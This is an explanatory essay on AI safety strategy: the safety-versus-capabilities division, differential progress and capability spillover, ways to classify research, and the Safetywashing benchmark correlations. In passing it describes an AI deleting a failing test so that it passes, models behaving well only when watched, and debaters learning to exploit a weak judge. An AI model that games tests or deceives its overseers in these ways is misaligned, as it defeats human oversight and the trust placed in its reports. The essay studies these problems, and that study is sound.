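# Safety Versus Capabilities, and the Adversarial Mindset, as Framings for AI Safety Strategy

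## What the two framings say and where they came from

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing AI systems from causing harm. Since the early 2010s, many people in the field have used two ideas to decide what to work on, what to fund and whom to work with. The first divides AI research into safety work, which they want to promote, and capabilities work, which they want to avoid or slow down. The second is the adversarial mindset, which comes from computer security and means examining a system as an attacker would, to find ways to make it fail. Both ideas have critics, some of whom used to rely on them.

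### Capabilities, alignment and safety

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do. A coding assistant, which writes and edits software on request, has become more capable if last year's version could write a single function and this year's can build a whole payroll system. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks the assistant to make a failing test pass, an aligned assistant fixes the fault that the test exposed, while a misaligned one might delete the test. Safety means avoiding harm, so a safe assistant does not wipe the customer database while tidying up or write a working virus for a stranger.

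These properties can come apart. The assistant that deletes the test may be extremely able. The one that writes the virus does exactly what its user intended, so it is aligned with that user and unsafe for everyone else. (A program too feeble to do anything is also fairly safe, though nobody would pay for it.)

Early writers on alignment meant more by the word than following instructions. As Nielsen (2024) recounts in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called in 2014 for intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein soon afterwards applied the word to a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. The virus-writing assistant is not aligned by either standard. The difficulty, as Nielsen notes, is that people disagree about what human values are, between cultures and even within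 one person. The narrower sense, following instructions, avoids that disagreement, but it makes malicious use a problem for safety rather than for alignment.

Safety has a broad and a narrow sense too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad sense in *What Is AI Safety?*, where they argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. That definition covers projects on biased hiring software as well as projects on AI systems that might seize power. They also show that researchers often talk as though only catastrophes from future systems counted. That habit goes back to the people who first planned around the safety–capabilities division, who were mostly worried about catastrophe.

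All three words describe AI systems most naturally. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" become much harder to use when applied to research. People can test whether an AI assistant can build a payroll system, but they can't test a research paper's effects when it is published, because those effects depend on what others later do with it.

### A plan about relative speed

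The division of research matters because of the plan it serves, which has three steps:

1. Dangerously capable AI is coming, whether or not any one group helps to build it.
2. The means of keeping it safe must be ready before it arrives.
3. So people who want a good outcome should advance safety faster than capabilities.

The third step is usually called differential progress, which means advancing safety faster, relative to capabilities, than would have happened otherwise. The aim is to have adequate safety methods before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose that researchers would otherwise build dangerous AI in ten years and find adequate safety methods in twelve. A project that brings the methods forward by three years would deliver them a year before the AI. If the project also brings the AI forward by two years, the methods arrive a year too late, which is still better than the original two-year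 gap. If it brings the AI forward by four years, the gap grows to three years, and the project has done more harm than good. This gain in capabilities from safety research is called capability spillover, and someone following the plan has to care about it as much as about the safety benefit.

Each step needs its own support. Readers who think governments could ban dangerous AI will reject the first step, and those who expect engineers to fix problems as they appear, as they did with early aircraft, will see no need for the second. The third depends on people being able to tell in advance which research will advance safety and which will advance capabilities.

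### From nanotechnology to AI

The plan derives from a proposal that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, when nanotechnology worried him at least as much as AI. He discussed threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and argued that trial and error is futile against them because humanity can't learn from its own extinction. He also thought that bans would be broken. Some country or company would probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, and with something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach could be fatal.

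He added that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps their order. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers could acquire the means to attack.

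Nielsen thinks that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as house locks are worth having though they don't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition to nuclear power has plausibly stopped or long delayed some nuclear technologies with large commercial potential, mostly by making them expensive to develop. If he is right, the first step of the plan needs weakening, because even if dangerous AI is coming, how soon it arrives may depend a good deal on how much resistance its builders meet.

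Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the human level, among the technologies most worth promoting. He wrote that it had its own dangers, but that humanity would have to face them eventually anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help against nanotechnology and other threats. Differential technological development thus favoured work on superhuman AI. Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree, and wonders whether people simply sort technologies according to whatever danger they are discussing. He gives other examples that are hard to classify. A missile shield looks defensive, but many analysts of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme argued that it would make a first strike by the United States more likely. Some people see geoengineering as a remedy for climate change, but Bostrom himself, in a later paper, warned against forms of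 it that would let individuals alter the climate on their own.

The principle is still useful in some cases. For example, it clearly favors flame-retardant building materials. But it is meant for judging the long-run effects of new technologies, and Nielsen finds that well-informed people give confident but opposite answers about those effects.

About ten years after Bostrom's paper, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the idea to AI and widened it from technologies to knowledge in general. Both worked at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in California devoted to the risks of superhuman AI. *Differential intellectual progress*, an article on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this community met, sets out their version, in which progress on AI safety should outpace progress on AI capability so that people build safe superhuman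 AI before any other kind. The article lists faster computers, better algorithms, larger datasets and advanced neuroscience as advances that increase risk, and computer security, methods of confining an AI system, and work on giving it benevolent goals as advances that reduce it.

According to LessWrong, faster computers are dangerous even though they would help a careful builder as much as a careless one, because the careful builder has more to do. Building friendly AI requires both a way to make AI and a theory of how to make it friendly, while building unfriendly AI requires only the first. Progress on ways to make AI therefore brings the careless builder closer to finishing, while the careful one still needs the theory. The argument is a good one, but it depends on making AI and making it friendly being separable problems. If researchers can learn how to make AI safe only by studying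 powerful systems, then some work on making AI is also work on the theory.

Tomasik then took up the idea in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, writing for people whose main aim is to reduce suffering and arguing that a gentler race to build AI would leave time to serve many different value systems. Bostrom returned to the theme in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage quoted in the essay *Differential technological development*, he pointed out that by "turning funding spigots on or off", funders can shape when a technology is developed and who develops it. This gave grant-makers a central role in the plan, and around the same time some of them began to spend large sums on AI risk. The most important was Open Philanthropy, which belonged to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out which uses of money and careers do the most good.

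Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that the plan did little to guide MIRI, whose researchers mostly asked what they would be unable to solve even if the problem were far simpler. On his account, the comparison of safety with capabilities started as a background consideration and became important only as effective altruists entered the field and justified research directions fairly directly by their expected consequences.

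### The safety-minded founders

People who believe dangerous AI is coming anyway can conclude either that they should stay out of building it or that a careful builder should get there first. Several people reached the second conclusion. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, which he regarded as a serious danger, and went on to co-found DeepMind, now part of Google. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in 2015 that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They launched OpenAI with others later that year, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017. Dario Amodei, who was lead author on an influential 2016 paper about AI safety problems, led OpenAI's work on scaling up its language models. He then left and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 with colleagues who wanted a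 company more focused on safety.

Bostrom made a similar argument in his 2002 paper. He held that a development which helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it, in which case it is an advantage. The case for a safety-minded AI developer is close to this, with a company in place of the country. The argument's weak point is that every contender can call itself responsible.

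Ngo thinks that the outcome discredits the people who pursued the plan. His history describes how alignment researchers' work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly) contributed to ChatGPT. He argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals cannot be trusted with great power, though he does not claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. Someone who believes that less careful companies would otherwise have led the field will judge the same events more kindly, and no one can test that belief directly.

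### Adversarial thinking and its three objects

The adversarial framing draws on security mindset, the habit of looking for ways to make a system fail and distrusting any design whose safety rests on unexamined assumptions. An ordinary engineer checks whether a system works under the conditions it will probably meet, while an attacker looks for the one condition that nobody planned for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, urged AI researchers to adopt security mindset. Ngo draws a parallel with software companies, where highly secure systems take different skills from ordinary programming and rarely come about unless security is some team's main priority. People in AI safety direct this kind of suspicion at flaws in a design, at the AI system itself, or at other people or organisations.

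The coding assistant's developer might run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. An engineer can check the sandbox for gaps without believing that anyone wants to exploit them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe how testers search for such flaws systematically by imagining an attacker. They write down a "threat model", which specifies the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and in "red-teaming" they act as an ill-intentioned user under realistic conditions.

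Suspicion of the AI system itself is a stronger position. The worry is that the assistant would look for the gap itself, and would behave well only while it expected someone to be watching. Ngo holds that the worst misbehaviour may be very rare and may occur mainly when models expect no one to detect it. If so, a clean test record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a deceptive system would behave best when tested. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers therefore doubt that observing behaviour will ever be enough. Some of them turn to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model.

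The third object is human. The developer's managers might know about the gap and release the assistant anyway. A rival company might copy the product and leave out the sandbox, or a researcher might call a project safety work when it mainly improves sales. Ngo believes that alignment researchers were far too slow to think this way. He thinks fear of criticising powerful people and a strong norm of charity kept them from saying openly when colleagues were lying or reasoning in self-serving ways. He includes himself in this criticism. He found that he had once downvoted a post on the subject, and thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

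An argument for one kind of suspicion does not carry over to another. The engineer can assume the worst of every sandbox and still trust her managers, and someone with good evidence that a company is reckless has learned very little about whether its model is deceptive. Distrusting people also carries a risk that distrusting a sandbox does not, because people react to it. A company treated as an enemy may stop sharing information with the people trying to check its work.

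### Why the question is pressing in 2026

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research, and some have halted training after safety incidents. Both developments give the dispute over labels practical consequences. A company that can direct thousands of automated researchers has to decide how many work on safety, and a company that halts training has to decide which work may continue. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because capabilities research gives clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on about a week's thought and a model that its author calls highly uncertain. If it is even roughly right, automation works against the second step of the plan,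 and safety will fall further behind unless someone deliberately gives it a larger share of the automated labour.

Others would draw the line between safety and capabilities differently. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues against a blanket ban on frontier AI research outside an international project. It favours speeding up the AI capabilities that help people understand events and make decisions, so that human judgement can keep pace for longer. On this view, some capabilities work should be promoted, much as Bostrom in 2002 counted superintelligence among the technologies to promote.

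## What makes research count as safety or capabilities work

Anyone who wants to promote safety work and slow capabilities work has to decide which projects are which. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models an AI developer that puts 50 percent of its computing power into capabilities research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. A real developer that copied this split would need a rule for which experiments count toward the 5 percent.

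People use at least five rules to classify a project as safety or capabilities work. They classify it by the property of AI systems it improves, its effect on the world, the researcher's motive, its topic or community, or whether it aims to prevent harm. Designing a faster chip counts as capabilities work under all five, but the classification of much of what safety researchers do depends on the rule.

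### Four hard cases

One hard case is debate between AI models, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. An AI system answers a question, and a second system, often a copy of the first, argues against the answer. A judge who knows less than either system decides which side won, and the developer uses the verdict to train the system. The hope is that a judge who could not assess the answer alone can still tell whether it holds up against the objections.

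Debate was meant to help people supervise AI, but in the 2018 paper it also made image classification more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports mixed results since then. Short debates did not make judges more accurate at answering questions about a long text they could not read in full. In a later study, where the debaters could again read a text hidden from the judge, debate worked better than advice from a single adviser. Training debaters against a weaker AI judge has raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

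Debate is one kind of scalable oversight, the family of methods that help people judge AI work that is too hard to check unaided. The second case is the critic model, another kind of scalable oversight, which points out errors in another model's answers so that a human reviewer can catch them. The third case is interpretability, and the last is narrow product research, such as teaching a payroll program the tax rules of one more country.

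### The property a project improves

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* classifies a project as safety work if it makes AI systems more aligned or less harmful, and as capabilities work if it makes them able to do more.

The payroll project is clearly capabilities work. Research on debate and critic models is both safety and capabilities work, because a judge who spots more false answers will train a model to be more honest and more accurate. An interpretability study may be neither, because it can change what researchers know about a model without changing the model.

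The word "alignment" is part of the problem. If an aligned system is one that does what its owner wants, then a chess program becomes more aligned whenever it plays better, since its owner wants it to win. Defining alignment by what a system tries to do avoids this, because a program can try to win and still lose. But outsiders mostly see results, so when a coding assistant leaves a bug in place, they can't easily tell whether it failed to find the bug or wasn't trying to.

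*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) instead distinguishes mainstream AI research, which has to show what a system can do, from alignment research, which has to show that nobody can make the system do certain things. A debate experiment that reports better mathematics scores would then be mainstream research, and one that looks for ways to fool the judge would be alignment research. This distinction is an improvement, but it classifies individual experiments, and a single project often contains both kinds.

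### The effect on the world

Differential progress depends on the effect test, which compares the world with a project to the world without it. A project is safety work if it mainly makes AI safer, and capabilities work if it mainly makes AI more capable.

It is also what Ngo mainly criticizes in *Defining alignment research*. He thinks the two words suit AI systems because language models tend to improve at many tasks roughly in parallel, so it makes sense to talk about their general capabilities and ask separately what goals they have. But he gives three reasons why the words work badly for research.

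Ngo's first reason is that the effects of research are hard to predict. Important work often connects distant subjects, and the connections may only become clear as the work proceeds. Physicists who began with the motions of the stars ended up with laws for objects on Earth, and Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led him to principles governing all life. Ngo expects breakthroughs in understanding neural networks to be useful in equally varied ways. He points out that researchers can use interpretability both to inspect a model's thinking and to adjust its internal activity so that it behaves more capably. MIRI even kept its theoretical research on agents secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities.

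Some of his other examples were forecasts. He thought that methods for drawing out what a model knows but doesn't report might extract knowledge about protein folding from AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. He also expected scalable oversight to become important for producing training data, and this forecast now has some support. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies debate as a form of self-play and reports that developers use self-play mainly to generate training data for weaker models.

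The history of great discoveries isn't enough to support Ngo's argument, though. Funders mostly compare ordinary proposals and rarely have to foresee a discovery as important as Darwin's. They may be right about those proposals often enough for the comparison to be worth making.

Ngo's second reason is that researchers disagree about which effects are good. Critic models give AI systems more accurate feedback, which lowers the risk that they learn the wrong goals. Better feedback also makes the systems easier to sell, which could shorten timelines and intensify competition. How someone weighs these effects depends largely on how hard they think alignment is. Yudkowsky thinks it is so hard that he regards most existing research as useless or harmful, while Christiano has defended work on RLHF and language-model agents. The two could agree about everything a project would cause and still disagree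 about whether to fund it. I find this the most serious of Ngo's objections, because better forecasting would not resolve that disagreement.

His third reason is that most machine-learning research is neither safety nor capabilities research. A better payroll program, for example, should be of little concern to someone worried about AI that matches or surpasses people at most work. Ngo calls such projects "applications research". He concludes that published comparisons between the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers are very misleading, since so many people in the field are building products. This is a good reason not to treat all research outside safety as dangerous, but a weaker reason to give up the distinction, which can be useful even if most research falls into neither category.

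TW123, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, keeps the effect test but adds a question about incentives. In TW123's view, research deserves support if it has a real chance of reducing existential risk, counting any harm from changed timelines, and if the market, governments and social status do not already reward it enough. Work on a critic model that every AI company would build anyway does poorly on the second condition, even if it makes the world safer. A funder can often tell whether a company would pay for something, though the effects of research remain just as hard to foresee.

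### A stricter meaning of alignment

One reply to Ngo is that the line looks blurred only because people now use "alignment" loosely. A stricter definition, closer to what early writers meant, covers only methods that will keep working on AI systems far more capable than any person or organisation. It excludes a technique that makes today's chatbots more obedient but would fail on such a system, even if the technique is useful.

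People who defend this view point to problems that nobody has to solve to build a profitable AI, such as how to train a system to be honest and kind. Some very able people have little compassion, so engineers could presumably build a very able AI without any. If they can, ordinary capabilities research won't produce a solution along the way, and the people working on one are doing something clearly different.

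This is a good answer to anyone who thinks alignment is just part of making a useful product. It is less helpful for sorting actual projects, because nobody can yet test a method on an AI far more capable than people. For example, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* warns that once debaters become more capable than their judge, training may reinforce sophisticated errors that the judge finds plausible. Whether debate meets the strict definition therefore depends on an unsolved problem. Interpretability is in a similar position, since current tools may not work on future systems. Only the payroll project clearly fails the definition.

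Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a partial substitute called "sandwiching", in which researchers choose tasks that a model does better than its supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good work out of the model, and the expert checks the result. Success would be encouraging, but researchers would still have to hope that the method carries over to tasks for which no expert exists.

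People also disagree about how strict the standard for solving alignment should be. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* requires that people be able to get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence from some superintelligent agents. More of today's research could plausibly contribute to that goal than to a method that must work on every possible system.

### The researcher's motive

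A commenter on *Defining alignment research* proposed classifying work by the researchers' goals rather than its effects. On this view, work is alignment research when "your research goals are primarily about how to make AIs aligned", and capabilities research when the goals are primarily about making AIs more capable.

Researchers already distinguish projects by motive. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper about training models through debate, lists other projects that used debate for translation, mathematics and factual accuracy. It differs from them chiefly in its motive, which is to find a way to train strong models with a weak judge. By the motive test, two teams could run much the same debates and only one would be doing safety work. The same goes for critic models. The payroll engineer is doing capabilities work if she only wants a more capable program.

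Interpretability is harder to classify, because many people who study neural networks just want to know how they work. Ngo's example is Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who he thinks has done more than almost anyone to benefit alignment. Ngo is confident that Olah cares about alignment, but says he can't tell how much of Olah's motivation is concern and how much is curiosity, and doubts that anyone could measure the split. He finds it odd that someone could read all of Olah's interpretability papers and still not know whether they were alignment research.

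The test can also be too broad. It would count training a new frontier model to study its safety as alignment research, even if the main result was a more powerful model. Ngo would bet that some people who scale up models at Anthropic see their work this way.

The commenter was willing to classify research done purely from curiosity as basic science, which is neither alignment nor capabilities work. The commenter thought judging motives was easier and less subjective than judging effects, because people usually say what their motives are, and researchers know their own goals better than they know the long-term consequences of their work. The commenter also wanted to advise people rather than rate them, and hoped that those who spend their days planning ever more capable systems would start asking whether those systems would be aligned.

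This is sensible advice for someone choosing a career. It works much less well when funding is at stake, because applicants then have a reason to claim the right motives. Ngo worries that grants would go to people who use the approved phrases, and that a research community that selects for beliefs will become factional. He also thinks most great breakthroughs have come from people intrinsically interested in their subject. He would rather an interpretability team hire someone fascinated by neural networks than someone who cares about good outcomes but finds the networks dull. Another reader disagreed, citing Sam Marks, who tries to make interpretability techniques useful and, in that reader's opinion, achieves more than most of the field as a result.

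The commenter who proposed the motive test eventually agreed that grant-makers should judge a proposal by whether it looks useful for alignment, whatever the applicant intends. Grant-makers would therefore still have to predict the research's effects.

### Topic and community

Under the topic test, a project is safety work if safety researchers recognise its subject as part of their field. Under a looser version, it is safety work if the people doing it belong to that field. Both versions are easy to apply, and a computer can do most of the sorting.

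In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted papers this way to measure how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one group.

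So the labels correspond to real social groups, although about half of those authors matched keywords from both lists. The labels are a less reliable guide to what the research is about. Roytburg and Miller place interpretability in the safety tradition and transparency in the ethics tradition, but note that both respond to the same problem, that people can't see how a model reaches its answers. Debate and critic models count as safety work when a paper presents them as scalable oversight, whereas a survey of training techniques treats debate as one technique among many.

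Official lists of topics produce odd results too. More than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments and universities worked on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which covers technical research on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It covers general-purpose AI but not narrow systems, so it excludes the payroll project, as one would expect, but also research to stop self-driving cars from hitting pedestrians. It includes research on making AI agents reliable, though the contributors say that progress there would help companies adopt agents as much as it would protect people.

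### The aim of preventing harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, a definition they call the Safety Conception. On a natural reading, "aims" refers to the project's goal rather than the researcher's motive, so a student who audits hiring software for bias only because she needs a degree is still doing safety research.

Under this definition, work on debate and critic models counts as safety research when it is meant to help supervise AI systems, but not when it is meant to improve translation. Interpretability research counts when it is meant to help people predict or prevent harmful behaviour. Most payroll research doesn't count, but a project to stop payroll software from underpaying people probably does, and so does the research on self-driving cars.

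The definition also includes many subjects that safety researchers have often treated as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list bias, misinformation, breaches of privacy, the use of artists' work without consent, damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power in private hands. Deliberate misuse counts as well, since the definition covers harm whether or not it is intended. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), however, limits AI safety to unintended harm and leaves deliberate attacks to AI security.

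Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, not just how people use the term. They think the concept should help to reduce harm and explain why the field's central projects belong together. They compare their own concept with two rivals, one that limits the field to catastrophes from future systems and one that limits it to the methods of safety engineering, the discipline that makes things like aircraft and power stations less dangerous.

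They argue that the catastrophic definition separates problems with the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such material. They also think the definition encourages gatekeeping. If two papers report similar, equally good experiments but only one claims that its results will carry over to future systems, only that one counts as safety research. The engineering definition has a different fault. It would exclude philosophical work on whether AI systems would seek power and proposals to license the largest models.

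If they are right, AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and researchers who study bias and those who study catastrophe should publish in the same places. Funders should also be open to proposals that never mention catastrophe.

### Whether the Safety Conception is too broad

The definition covers both hiring software and human extinction, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it leaves out a good deal of ethical research on AI, because that research is not mainly about preventing harm. Some of it is about who may legitimately hold power over others, or what justice requires for people whom an AI system has already harmed. Other researchers look for ways to use AI to improve people's lives, for example through new forms of political representation.

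Whether Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition can guide research priorities is a separate question. To show that it would reduce harm, they imagine three research communities. The first ranks every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent. The second ranks only projects about future catastrophes this way, and the third ranks only projects that use engineering methods. They conclude that the first community would do best.

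That is almost certainly true if the community can judge every project accurately. Real funders can't, so they specialise and use categories as shortcuts. A funder who believes that AI could kill everyone, and that few others are working on the problem, may do more good by considering only catastrophic risks, even if she sometimes rejects a better privacy project.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate part of this worry. They say work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it wouldn't. Someone who gives great weight to human extinction could accept their definition and still expect work on catastrophes to prevent more harm. The definition can settle who belongs to the field and who should have a voice in policy debates, but people who accept it would still have to decide how to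 compare a small chance of extinction with the near certainty of unfair hiring.

It also provides no test for capabilities work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to several fields at once, so a debate project that aims to prevent harm counts as safety research no matter how much it speeds up AI. A funder who wants safety to advance faster than capabilities would still need to know how large that speed-up is.

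## How safety research speeds up capabilities and how to measure it

People disagree widely about how much safety research speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten timelines. Others think the effect is so small that most safety researchers can ignore it.

### How the spillover happens

Safety research can make AI products more usable. Nobody would buy a household robot that occasionally injures a child, so a researcher who fixes the fault makes the robot safer and also lets its maker sell it. The maker can then spend the profits on a more powerful robot. Similarly, companies hesitate to rely on a chatbot that confidently states falsehoods. RLHF is the main historical example, because it helped turn language models into ChatGPT.

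Safety research can also speed up capabilities by improving training data. People's ratings of a model's answers become less useful for training once the model does work that people can't assess. A critic model that finds a subtle mistake in a proof helps keep a human reviewer from being misled, but the developer can also use its findings to decide which proofs to reward in training.

Interpretability research can also speed up capabilities because, according to *safety isn't safety without a social model*, people who can see what they are building can build it faster. It is less clear how often this has happened. In an online debate soon after ChatGPT's release, one defender of interpretability could not name a leading model that it had made more accurate, while another participant expected it to inspire better designs.

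Finally, safety work can draw money and talent into the field. An impressive demonstration attracts investors and engineers, most of whom will fund or work on capabilities. Warnings can have the same effect, because saying that AI could overpower humanity implies that it could become extraordinarily powerful. Testing models won't detect this effect, since it can happen without any technical result.

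### A simple test

Suppose that the field makes r units of safety progress a year and that dangerous AI will arrive in T years. By then the field will have made rT units. A new project adds s units but brings the deadline forward by t years, so the total becomes r(T − t) + s. The project therefore helps only if

s > r × t

Suppose r is 10 and s is 3. If the project shortens the available time by two months, the field loses 1.7 units and gains 3, which leaves it 1.3 units ahead. If the project shortens it by five months, the field loses 4.2 units and gains 3, which leaves it 1.2 units behind. The field breaks even at 3.6 months.

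A project with s = 3 would be worth almost a third of everything the field achieves in a year. One worth a thousandth of the field's yearly output would do more harm than good if it brought the deadline forward by more than about nine hours, though a project that small will usually have a tiny effect on the deadline too.

If r stays constant, T drops out of the formula, so someone who expects dangerous AI in five years and someone who expects it in thirty should reach the same verdict. But r will probably rise, because as dangerous AI gets closer, researchers will have more realistic systems to study, and probably more money and better AI assistants. If r had reached 30 by the final year and the project removed two months of that year, the loss would be 5 units, and the project with s = 3 would do harm.

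The effect of losing time, though, depends on which months are lost. If safety progress depends on having advanced systems to study, a project that speeds up AI today may shorten the present period, when r is low, and leave the more productive final period intact. The forum thread *What are your thoughts on the argument that advancing capabilities could help* includes a stronger version of this argument: the final period matters most and would go better if it came sooner, so people should hurry towards it. The contributor who describes this version rejects it, mainly because they don't accept that safety work near the end is the main thing to plan for.

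Researchers might also try to raise r deliberately by improving the AI skills that safety work needs, such as conceptual reasoning. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses this idea and the obvious objection that weakness in the same skills holds back both alignment and capabilities, so improving them would raise r and t together.

The test also treats all safety progress as interchangeable. Some research has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before, and hiring more people doesn't shorten it much. This serial time is the critical resource in the toy model in *a note about differential technological development*, where artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, is 26 years away and a project brings it two years closer. If the essential research needs 25 years in sequence, the project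 is fatal because it leaves only 24, however much other safety work it produces. The post concludes that research which advances both alignment and capabilities usually does more harm than good, even when it advances alignment more.

The biggest practical problem is that t is rarely known and s has no agreed unit. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* worried that people could therefore reach any conclusion they liked, and would tend to judge their own work good on balance.

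### Avoiding spillover altogether

Someone who can't estimate t might look for projects where it is close to zero. Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of forum posts from 2022, recommended this. Under its rule, safety research should avoid "capabilities externalities", another name for capability spillover, and researchers should show by measurement that a method improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. General capabilities include prediction, reasoning, planning, efficiency and following clear instructions. Specialised applications such as climate modelling don't count, so the rule wouldn't restrict the payroll engineer's work.

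The series illustrates the rule with image recognition. Models that classify ordinary images more accurately also tend to be better at anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input is unlike anything in their training data. A researcher could therefore improve anomaly detection just by building a better classifier, but under the rule this would not count as safety progress. The researcher has to find a method that detects anomalies better than the model's accuracy would predict. Researchers will need such a method anyway, because on the existing trend even a perfect classifier would score only about 88 percent on the anomaly test.

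The same approach can divide a vague goal such as truthfulness into accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies) and honesty (reporting what one believes). The series treats accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety goals. It grants that capability gains might one day be worth accepting if safety research could not advance without them, but says that more than a dozen lines of research can avoid them for now.

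Critics reply that the rule excludes too much useful work. Most safety research that solves a real problem in today's systems will make those systems more valuable, and this is as true of honesty and robustness as of RLHF. Defenders answer that a more valuable system isn't necessarily more capable in general. They accept that companies will deploy a safer system more readily, but consider this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. The distinction makes the rule easier to apply, but it leaves out spillover through sales and investment.

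Choosing the project with the least capabilities spillover can also be a mistake. Suppose one project yields one unit of safety and no capabilities, while another takes the same effort and yields ten units of safety and one of capabilities. Minimising spillover means choosing the first, but the second is better unless its one unit of capabilities reduces safety by more than nine units.

One critic guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. If dangerous AI is ten years away and the speedup is a full 1 percent, it would arrive about five weeks early. With r at 10, the field would lose 1 percent of its safety progress. It would lose far more by avoiding 30 percent of all safety topics.

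*I Would Have Solved Alignment* similarly criticizes people who stay out of AI, or don't publish their alignment research, because they fear shortening AI timelines. It calls this "individual withdrawal" and considers nearly all of it highly counterproductive.

These arguments make a strong case against avoiding spillover in general, but the 1 percent figure is a rough guess about the average project. Others in the same debate thought that people worried about AI safety had produced some of the most valuable ideas in the field, citing RLHF. If a few projects cause most of the spillover, researchers should look hard for those projects and worry much less about the rest.

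### The Safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for spillover's close relative, capability gains that people mistake for safety progress. They asked whether benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, measure safety separately from capability. Their main analysis covered 26 chat models, including Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are now old. The procedure had three steps:

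1. They collected each model's scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the twelve scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured 70.8 percent of the variation between the chat models, and each model's value on it became its capability score.
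3. They scored the models on safety benchmarks, arranged so that higher always meant safer, and calculated how closely the safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means that the two rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −100 percent means that one reverses the other.

Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40 percent low. For comparison, they noted that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

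| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering hard questions, for oversight experiments | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Avoiding social bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
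| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

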